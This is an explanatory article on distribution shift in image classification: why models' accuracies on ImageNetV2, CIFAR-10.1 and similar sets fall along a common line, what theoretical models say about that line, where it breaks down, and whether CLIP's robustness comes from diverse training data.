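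The selection-frequency votes could not show whether people would name the new images less accurately. Trained people name them almost as accurately as the original images, much like the students in the small CIFAR-10 test. The new images can therefore be harder for models without being noticeably harder for people who know the classes. The five researchers helped to write the labelling guide, so they are not typical people, but their results show that people can be equally accurate on both sets.

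Models have since caught up with these people on the original images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) retested the old sample with updated labels, and the ViT-3B model scored 97.8%, compared with 97.4% for the best person. The person was still ahead on inanimate objects, by 99.0% to 98.1%. That comparison did not include the new images. On those, the best model in 2020 was about 10 points behind the best person at recognising objects.

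## Why do different models lose accuracy along a common line?

Unlike the trained people, all the models clearly lost accuracy on the new images, and their losses were very regular. On both benchmarks, a model's score on the original images usually predicts its score on the new ones to within a point or two. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

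with both accuracies in per cent. For a 152-layer ResNet that scored 78.3% on the original images, the formula gives 66.7%, and the network actually scored 67.0%.

Standard theory does not predict a common line. *Accuracy on the Line* explains that the usual theorems only limit how far a model's accuracy can change, and that this limit depends on how different the two distributions are. If the limit were 15 points, one model at 93% could lose 2 points and another 14. In practice, models with the same original score lose about the same amount, even if they work in very different ways.

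### How widely the line holds

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Some conditions used new, unaltered photographs or video frames. Others used ImageNet pictures with artificial changes, such as noise, blur or simulated snow.

They fitted lines to the scores of 78 standard networks, meaning those trained on ImageNet's usual training images without special measures to make them robust. They measured each line's fit with r², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 (rounded) on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in varied scenes, and one set of video frames. It was only 0.83 on another set of video frames, whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

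The study also included 86 models designed to be more robust, for example through training on deliberately altered images. Most of them were little or no more accurate on new photographs than the line predicted. Robustness to artificial changes was a poor guide to performance on ImageNetV2. After Taori and colleagues adjusted for original accuracy, ImageNetV2 performance had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar changes, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples.

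*Accuracy on the Line* extended the test to other kinds of image and to older methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and scored each one on images like its training images and on images from a different distribution. The table shows some of the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | r² | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
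| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| ImageNet, then wildlife photographs | Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
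| Wildlife photographs only | Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

For CIFAR-10, the researchers also varied the settings of each method, stopped training early, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of the training images. These changes affected a model's accuracy on the original images, but the model stayed on the line. A half-trained network therefore loses about as much accuracy as a fully trained but simpler method that was equally accurate on the original images.

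Larger networks often lose less accuracy, but this too may only reflect their higher original accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with gradually increasing changes, compared different sizes of a network called DeiT3 and found that the larger versions lost less. Once the researchers controlled for original accuracy, however, size correlated negatively (−0.36) with accuracy on the changed images.

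### A model with easy and hard images

In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues show how a simple difference between two test sets could produce a line. Suppose that every image is either easy or hard. A classifier has an error rate of e on easy images and κe on hard ones, where κ is the same for all classifiers. If a share p of the original images and a share q of the new ones are hard, then

original error = (1 − p)e + pκe = e × [1 + p(κ − 1)]

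new error = (1 − q)e + qκe = e × [1 + q(κ − 1)]

Dividing one by the other removes e, the only quantity that differs between classifiers:

new error / original error = [1 + q(κ − 1)] / [1 + p(κ − 1)] = r

Every classifier's error rate therefore rises by the same factor, r. In terms of accuracy, written as a fraction,

new accuracy = r × original accuracy + (1 − r)

For example, suppose classifiers make 11 times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones, and the share of hard images rises from 10% to 22%. Each classifier's overall error rate then rises from 2.0 to 3.2 times its error rate on easy images, so r = 3.2 / 2.0 = 1.6. A classifier with error rates of 4% on easy images and 44% on hard ones falls from 92% accuracy to 87.2%. One with error rates of 1% and 11% falls from 98% to 96.8%. The better classifier's lead grows from 6 points to 9.6, as seen on CIFAR-10.

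However, the two-group model does not match the CIFAR-10 results in detail. In the model, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the original images must have e = 0, so it makes none on the new images either, and the line has to pass through 100% on both sets. (The last step of the published derivation omits the constant 1 − r, which hides this.) But the line fitted to the CIFAR-10 results reaches only about 96.5% on the new images when original accuracy is 100%. With a slope of 1.62, the model also requires every error rate to rise by a factor of 1.62, but the measured factors ranged from 1.7 to about 3 and tended to be larger for the more accurate networks.

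Recht and colleagues offer the two-group model only as an illustration. It shows that a change in the mix of images can lower every classifier's accuracy without changing the ranking, but real test sets contain more than two levels of difficulty.

### A continuous scale of difficulty

In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues replace the two groups with a continuous range. They also measure accuracy on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the value z that has that share of the standard bell curve's area to its left. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2, so going from 50% to 84.1% counts as much as going from 84.1% to 97.7%. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The ImageNet scores fit a straight line better on this scale than on the ordinary one.

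Suppose a classifier with skill s correctly labels an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ). This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty. Suppose also that the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

To find a classifier's accuracy over the whole set, let Z be a random number from the standard bell curve. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is at most s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is at most s. For a randomly chosen image, Z + τ is the sum of two independent bell-curve quantities, so it also follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

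accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

and on the probit scale the accuracy is simply

z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Each classifier has the same skill on both test sets. Solving this equation for s on the original set and substituting it into the equation for the new set gives

z(new) = u × z(original) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

where 1 marks the original set and 2 the new one. Neither u nor v depends on the classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line. If only the average difficulty changes, u is 1 and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale.

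If image difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 in two test sets, but its mean is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, a classifier with skill 2 falls from Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% accuracy to Φ(1.5/√2) = 85.6%. One with skill 3 falls from 98.3% to 96.1%. The better classifier loses about a third as many points, but its error rate rises by a larger factor (2.3 against 1.8). The CIFAR-10 networks showed both patterns, and the two-group model cannot produce the second.

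The published scores can be converted to the probit scale to see how even the losses are.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| AlexNet, without data augmentation | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% | 7.1 | 0.57 |
| Best AutoAugment network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
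| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 0.37 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Among the CIFAR-10 models in this table, the largest drop in percentage points is more than four times the smallest, but the probit drops differ by only about a third. The CIFAR-10 models also lost more than the ImageNet models on the probit scale, even though most of them lost fewer percentage points.

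The probit scale also helps explain why the slope was 1.7 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.1 on ImageNet. In the example where mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, a classifier at 50% falls to 36.2% and one at 76.0% falls to 63.8%, so the slope between them is about 1.1. The slope between the classifiers at 92.1% and 98.3% is about 1.7. The same change in difficulty therefore produces a steeper line when scores are close to 100%, as they are on CIFAR-10.

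This makes CIFAR-10's steeper slope weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than it first seemed. The AutoAugment network had the highest original score, yet it lost about as much on the probit scale as AlexNet did. This is better evidence, because if reusing the test set had inflated the newest scores most, the AutoAugment network should have lost more.

Recht and colleagues stress that the difficulty model is not a true explanation either. It assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. This is roughly right, because ImageNet models share many errors. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a "confusion score" based on the probabilities that classifiers assign to the classes. Shifted test sets contained more images with high scores, and the paper identifies this as a major source of the drop in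 accuracy.

A score calculated from classifiers' outputs can show which images are hard for classifiers, but not why they are hard or whether people also find them hard.

### Why classifiers can respond alike to the same shift

*Accuracy on the Line* derives a similar line from the features of the images instead of assuming a level of difficulty for each one. It describes an image by d numbers. In one class these numbers scatter around a point μ, and in the other around the opposite point −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier divides the two classes with a flat boundary, described by a direction θ of length 1. Its accuracy on the probit scale is

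z(original) = (θ · μ) / σ

where θ · μ measures how well the classifier's direction matches the true difference between the classes.

The new images differ in three ways. The distance between the classes changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the class centres move by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

z(new) = (α/γ) × z(original) + β(θ · Δ) / (γσ)

The last term, θ · Δ, could differ for every classifier and scatter them around the line, but it is typically only about 1/√d when the number of dimensions, d, is large. This is because a random direction is then almost certainly nearly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions and α/γ = 0.7, the term almost disappeared. At that ratio, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy would fall to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% would fall to 75.8%.

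The theory also predicts when models should stop following the line. The random-direction argument no longer applies if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifiers, or if a classifier has learned about the shift from other data. Models can also depart from the line if the spread of the images changes more in some directions than in others.

The researchers tested the last prediction by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, but ordinary noise changes each pixel independently. With this noise, r² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the pictures. This supports the theory's account of one exception, although real photographs are much more complicated than two bell-shaped clouds of points.

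ImageNet-A, a test set whose makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, is a different kind of exception. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing on these photographs. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The line bends sharply at ResNet-50's level because the makers used that network to choose the images.

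### Effective robustness

If most of a model's accuracy on new images follows from its original accuracy, researchers need a way to tell whether a new technique does anything more. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new images − accuracy that the line predicts

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy predicted by the line for standard models. On the ImageNet line, a model at 80% should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new images. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points, even though it has lost 9 points. The line predicts 74.2% for a model at 85%. If that model scores 73%, its effective robustness is about −1.2 points, although it is more accurate than the first model on both sets.

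High effective robustness is therefore not enough by itself to prefer a model. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images when a technique is added to a given model. In one test they report, which scores each model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for ResNet-50 networks, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that the training lowered accuracy on the test. It had reduced the drop in accuracy between frames only by making the networks less accurate to begin with.

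Effective robustness also depends on the baseline. Taori and colleagues fit theirs on the logit scale, log[p / (1 − p)] for an accuracy p, which stretches high accuracies much as the probit scale does. The choice of baseline matters most for models more accurate than those used to fit the line. The best model in the 2019 study scored 82.9% on ImageNet, but newer ones exceed 91%. For a model at 91%, the straight line predicts 80.8% on ImageNetV2, while subtracting PNASNet's probit drop of 0.36 gives 83.7%. A model that scored 82% on ImageNetV2 would therefore have positive effective robustness by the first baseline and negative by the second.

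The main exceptions in Taori and colleagues' study were some models trained on much larger image collections, which scored slightly above the line on several sets of new photographs. Training on smaller random portions of ImageNet lowered accuracy on both the original test set and ImageNetV2, but left the models on the same line.

### Where original accuracy stops predicting new accuracy

Two classifiers with the same original score can perform very differently on some new images. *Accuracy on the Line* shows this with Camelyon17, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue in which classifiers must detect breast cancer that has spread. The researchers trained classifiers on tissue from some hospitals and tested them on tissue from another, where staff stained and scanned the samples differently. Among classifiers that scored 95% on tissue from the original hospitals, accuracy at the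 new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

The variation on Camelyon17 remained when the researchers averaged each design over ten training runs. Starting from networks already trained on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it. One possible reason for the variation is that many images come from the same slide and resemble each other, so the test set contains less information than its size suggests. When the researchers imitated this by building a CIFAR-10 test set from altered copies of a few pictures, the results became much more scattered. It is unclear how much of the variation on Camelyon17 this explains.

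Models that are more accurate on the original images can even be less accurate on new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining wrong labels in the training data with spurious cues, which are features that happen to predict the label but have nothing to do with the object. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, after colouring the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer and mislabelling some of them. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour was a weaker clue. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the original kind of digits also did better on the new ones, but when many were wrong, the networks that did better on the original kind did worse on the new ones.

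The team repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. They corrupted each label with probability 0.5. Among networks that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, higher original accuracy went with lower new accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the networks had not memorised them all, for example because training had stopped early. Further tests indicated that the reversal also required spurious cues, such as the region in these images.

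Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features to reach a decision. The useful features cannot account for a wrong label, so the classifier has to give weight to irrelevant features to memorise it. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features, and new images shift each of these by an average of 0.5 in the direction that favours a wrong decision. The total then changes by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. With 400 such features it changes by 20, while the random variation in the total only doubles. Together, these small changes can outweigh the useful features and reverse the decision.

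A larger training set with the same proportion of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised original accuracy but lowered accuracy on the shifted data. The simulations show that a reversal is possible, but they don't establish that it is common. They corrupted half the labels, a very high rate compared with the roughly 12% of wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found among ImageNet's original validation images. The theory also assumes that the shift pushes the irrelevant features in a harmful direction.

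The line can also differ between families of models. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 image-only models, trained on ImageNet's class labels, with 39 vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. It tested both families on ImageNet and on five other sets, including drawings and photographs of objects in unusual settings. The vision-language models often did better on the other sets than image-only models with similar or higher ImageNet scores, probably in part because their training data were more varied. A single line through both families would therefore predict accuracy on those sets poorly.

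Shi and colleagues measure how far a model's wrong answers on ImageNet are from the right ones. They take the distance between the two classes in WordNet's tree of word meanings and average it over all of the model's mistakes. Calling an ostrich a crane is a smaller mistake than calling it a lion. Across both families, models with smaller average distances tended to be more accurate on the shifted sets. The researchers suggest that such models rely more on features that persist across images, such as an ostrich's long neck, and less on background, such as the grass behind it. The correlation is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it.

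*Accuracy on the Line* also found a separate line for networks trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures for these networks and restricted their answers to the ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR-10's ten. The ImageNet networks lost some accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 that had the same CIFAR-10 accuracy. This suggests that the usual drop occurs partly because networks trained on CIFAR-10 have learned some peculiarities of its pictures, and partly because the new pictures are harder for current networks in general. Wrong labels in CIFAR-10.2 could contribute to the second part of the drop.

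### Do benchmarks with a clear line test the wrong thing?

Accuracy on old and new images usually rises together, although spurious cues ought to cause trouble on new images. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern should not reassure us, because most benchmarks used to test for reliance on spurious cues do not change those cues in a way that would harm a classifier.

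Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier can learn to label a picture "cow" whenever it contains grass. Photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass would expose this, but new photographs of cows on other pastures would not, because grass is still a good clue there.

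An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the new images reverse the link between the cue and the label or weaken it enough. A classifier that relies more on the cue can then gain accuracy on the old images and lose it on the new ones, so the strong positive relation between the two accuracies disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading benchmarks and found that most still showed a clear line. They recommend building tests from real events that break these links, such as a pandemic.

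Even when accuracy on a whole test set follows a common line, the classifiers that do better overall can also do worse on some groups of images. Suppose that 10% of the new images show animals against unusual backgrounds. One classifier gets 60% of these right and 80% of the rest, for a total of 78%. Another relies more on backgrounds and gets 40% and 90%, so its total is higher, at 85%, although it is 20 percentage points worse on the unusual images.

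Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search for such groups in widely used benchmarks. They found groups of new images on which models with higher accuracy on the original images had lower accuracy, and some of these groups made up more than half of the new images. Any search through thousands of images will find some groups like this by chance, so a small group would be weak evidence. Groups that cover half a test set and whose images share a recognisable feature are stronger evidence.

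These criticisms don't invalidate the line on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2. Both sets closely resemble the originals, so any misleading backgrounds in the old images are probably about as common in the new ones. The line is good evidence that a more accurate classifier will also do better on new images collected in the same way, but not that it would do better where the usual backgrounds, or the stains on a tissue sample, no longer match the labels.

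## Does training on larger and more varied image collections reduce the loss?

Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main exceptions to the common line were trained on far larger image collections than ImageNet. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, was further above the line than any of them. Several teams have since investigated whether CLIP is better at classifying unfamiliar images or whether its training data just included more kinds of image.

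### Losses between separately built collections

Researchers knew before deep learning became popular that a model trained on one image collection often does badly on another. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared popular collections, partly by testing how well models trained on one performed on the rest. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) summarises the result using cars as an example. A model trained to recognise cars in one collection could do well on unused images from that collection but poorly on cars from another. Adding training images from other collections often lowered accuracy on the first collection's test images.

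These are a different kind of loss from the drop on a replication test set, where any difference between old and new images is unintended. Two separately built collections can differ in their sources, search words and photographic style, and even in what their makers counted as a car. A large loss between them shows that a model depends on one collection's peculiarities, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers had inflated the scores on that collection by reusing its test images.

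To build ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and others published in 2019, crowd workers photographed objects from ImageNet's classes with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Most photographs of chairs on the web show an upright chair in a room, but a chair in ObjectNet may be lying on its side on a bed. A classifier then can't use the usual pose or background to recognize the chair.

Classifiers can lose several times more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues trained a network on about 464,000 ImageNet pictures. It scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 24.0% on ImageNetV2 and 9.1% on ObjectNet, so it lost about a quarter of its accuracy on ImageNetV2 and over 70% on ObjectNet. The comparison is rough because the network was weak and ObjectNet covers only some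 of ImageNet's classes. Shi and colleagues also found that ImageNetV2 resembles ImageNet more closely than their other shifted test sets do, including ObjectNet.

### Can networks tell large web collections apart?

Torralba and Efros also trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 collections a picture came from, and it did much better than chance. Liu and He repeated the experiment with modern networks and three much larger collections: YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a web crawl). After training on a million images from each, a network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

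In a similar test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the best network had scored only 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Liu and He also ran a control in which the three collections were random portions of YFCC. Their network then did no better than guessing on new images, as expected when the sets differ only by chance.

The large collections also differ in what a network can learn from them. Liu and He trained networks without labels on six collections, including ImageNet, and measured each network's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce, not a drop in accuracy) on all six. On each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, was not the best on any single collection but had the lowest average loss.

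Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks recognise these collections largely by traces of image resizing. The collections store pictures at different sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves faint patterns. The researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, originally 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the researchers disrupted the traces by shrinking all pictures to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

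Saleknia and Sabokrou then looked for differences in content alone. They described each picture by the output of DINOv2, a network trained to be insensitive to changes such as cropping and colour. They used a standard procedure to sort these descriptions into three groups, without using any information about which collection each picture came from. Under the best matching of groups to collections, 46.95% of pictures were in the group matched to their own collection. They conclude that the collections barely differ in content.

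That conclusion is probably too strong. Sorting pictures into groups finds the most prominent differences, such as people against products, so the groups may not match the collections even if one collection has far more products than another. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions to predict each picture's collection was right for 66.9% of pictures. The descriptions may still contain some traces of resizing, so this figure is also inconclusive. The 84.7% does overstate how much the content differs, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose when moved from one collection to another.

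### How CLIP works

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Their training, called contrastive training, uses large batches of captioned images and adjusts both networks so that each image's list moves closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for the other captions.

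To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the text network converts each description to numbers. CLIP assigns the image to the class whose description is closest to it. It can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes without training on ImageNet's labels.

According to Fang and colleagues, most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. No earlier training technique had reduced the accuracy loss as much on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

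*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compares scores for three models that use ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. One is OpenAI's model, and the others were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and on LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its duplicates and near-duplicates.

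| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million | 63.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 55.1% | 43.9% |
| LAION-200M | 62.1% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet's training images | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% |

Adding just over a million ImageNet pictures to LAION-200M raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNetV2, but did not raise it on ObjectNet. Pictures from ImageNet's own sources evidently improve accuracy on ImageNet and its replication, but help little in recognizing objects in unusual positions.

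OpenAI's small CLIP model scored 56.0% on ImageNetV2, 7.4 points below its ImageNet score. The line for ImageNet models predicts 50.2%, so its effective robustness (its accuracy above the line) was 5.8 points. But a model can also rise above the line by getting worse. If PNASNet, the best model in the 2019 study, answered at random on a little under a quarter of the images, it would score about 63.4% on ImageNet and 55.2% on ImageNetV2, almost the same as the small CLIP. Without the random answers, PNASNet is 16 points more accurate than the small CLIP on ImageNetV2, so it is the better choice for pictures like those.

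### Which part of CLIP's training mattered?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues list five that might explain its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the use of text descriptions to classify, and contrastive training. The number of images was already an unlikely explanation, because earlier experiments had shown that models trained on random portions of a collection stay on the same line.

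To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet comes from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. For 94% of these, the text contained the class name. They then trained some networks to match the images with their captions, as CLIP does, and others to predict the class labels.

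Both kinds of network followed roughly the same line, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting the caption-trained networks from OpenAI's fully trained text network made them more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

The team also tried removing the captions from YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training produces robust models. They started with a network trained only on the pictures, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above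 the line for ImageNet models.

The wording of the class descriptions did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred trials, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing would. Networks trained on ImageNet images with various contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues therefore credit the gain almost entirely to the training images, which were more diverse than ImageNet's. They think the captions helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI use a wide range of pictures without paying anyone to label them consistently.

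The experiments are strong evidence that captions and contrastive training are not the cause, but weaker evidence that diversity is. They compared whole collections that differ in many respects, and none varied the diversity of the images alone. YFCC and ImageNetV2 also both take their images from Flickr, which may explain some of YFCC's advantage on that test set.

### Had CLIP already seen images like the test images?

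A collection of 400 million web pictures may contain many that closely resemble the test images. Good scores on a supposedly unfamiliar test set would then be weaker evidence that a model can handle new images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) looked for such overlap by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model assigns to training and test pictures.

Researchers found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates for only 0.04% of them. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the drawings with near-identical matches in its training data, but only 35% of those with the least similar matches.

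By contrast, more of ImageNet's validation images had near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set (about 2.7%) than in LAION-400M (0.14%). This gives models trained on ImageNet a small advantage on the original test images, at most about 0.7 points for ResNet-50 by the same calculation as for CIFAR-10's near-duplicates.

A correlation between similarity and accuracy doesn't show that the similar pictures caused the high scores, because drawings with close matches may also be easier. The team therefore removed the matches and retrained the model:

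1. They combined LAION-200M with ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining pictures.

For ImageNet-Sketch, 8.3 million pictures were removed from CLIP's training data so that none of the rest was closer to the test images than ImageNet's own pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet score, would be expected to get about 14%. Closely matching pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on drawings.

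The procedure removed far fewer pictures for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, about 270,000 each, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. When the team removed the matches for six test sets at once, a total of 12.4 million pictures, the model still scored 58.6% on ImageNetV2 and 44.4% on ObjectNet.

This procedure removed only the closest matches. If a test image was a drawing of a dog, drawings of cats and cars could stay in the training set, and a model could learn from them how drawings work in general. Some of the same researchers tested this possibility a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier procedure, or more than 10 million, were drawings, paintings or similar artwork.

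To remove whole styles, the 2024 team labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, artwork or ambiguous. They trained a classifier on most of these and applied it strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures it accepted as photographs were photographs. It accepted 57 million pictures from LAION-200M. The team then trained CLIP models on this set and on two other sets of the same size. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets, and the table gives average accuracy on these cleaned sets. The photographic test sets include ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

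| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million pieces of artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on artwork fell by more than half when the training set contained no artwork. The ratio between the models stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so the team expects it to hold for larger ones. They conclude that CLIP's success on artwork came mostly from training on artwork, which contradicts the more optimistic reading of the 2023 results.

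Training only on photographs did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The resulting model also had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, taken together, as models trained on all of LAION. CLIP's gain on these sets therefore doesn't depend on artwork in the training data.

Accuracy on ObjectNet could still depend on having trained on the right kinds of photograph. Fifty-seven million web photographs probably include many that show objects lying on their sides or in unexpected places. The 2023 procedure would have left most of these photographs in, just as it left in most of the artwork. Repeating the 2024 experiment for ObjectNet would mean removing every photograph with an unusual viewpoint or background, and those are much harder to define as a category than drawings are.

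Why CLIP does well on ObjectNet may not matter to someone who needs a classifier, as long as the training set covers the kinds of images they will use it on. A model trained on images of chairs from every angle is useful whether or not it could have generalized to unfamiliar angles. But the results on artwork suggest that a large training set gives limited protection against losing accuracy on kinds of images it lacks.

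### How much do current models lose?

The CLIP experiments are two to five years old, and many of them used small models. Volkov and colleagues tested newer models in their 2026 relabelling study, but reported overall accuracy only for ImageNet's original validation images.

The team's figures on label errors still set limits on how well two of these models can have done on ImageNetV2. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer for 6,801 of its 10,000 images, and the answer matched the label for 88.85% of those. Both models were therefore right on 60.4% of the set. On the 32.0% where they disagreed, at most one of them can have matched the label. The average of their two accuracies must lie between

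60.4% and 60.4% + 32.0%/2 = 76.4%

The two models averaged 79.6% on the original images, scored by the original labels. They therefore lost at least about 3 points on average, and probably more, because they could reach the upper limit on ImageNetV2 only if one of them was right every time they disagreed. Some of the 3 points could come from differences in scoring, such as the ImageNet figures leaving out the 3.8% of images that show none of the classes. The results suggest that current models still lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, but don't show whether these models lose less than CLIP did.

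By the same reasoning, the average for ObjectNet is between 58.4% and 76.3%. Each of the two models scored at least 58.4%, compared with 44.1% for OpenAI's small CLIP model from 2021. This is a clear improvement, though the studies may have differed in how many classes a model could choose from.

Volkov and colleagues also tested models on separate close-up crops of all 96,051 objects that their annotators had marked in ImageNet's validation images. Cropping removes most of the background, and many of the objects are small and hard to recognise without it.

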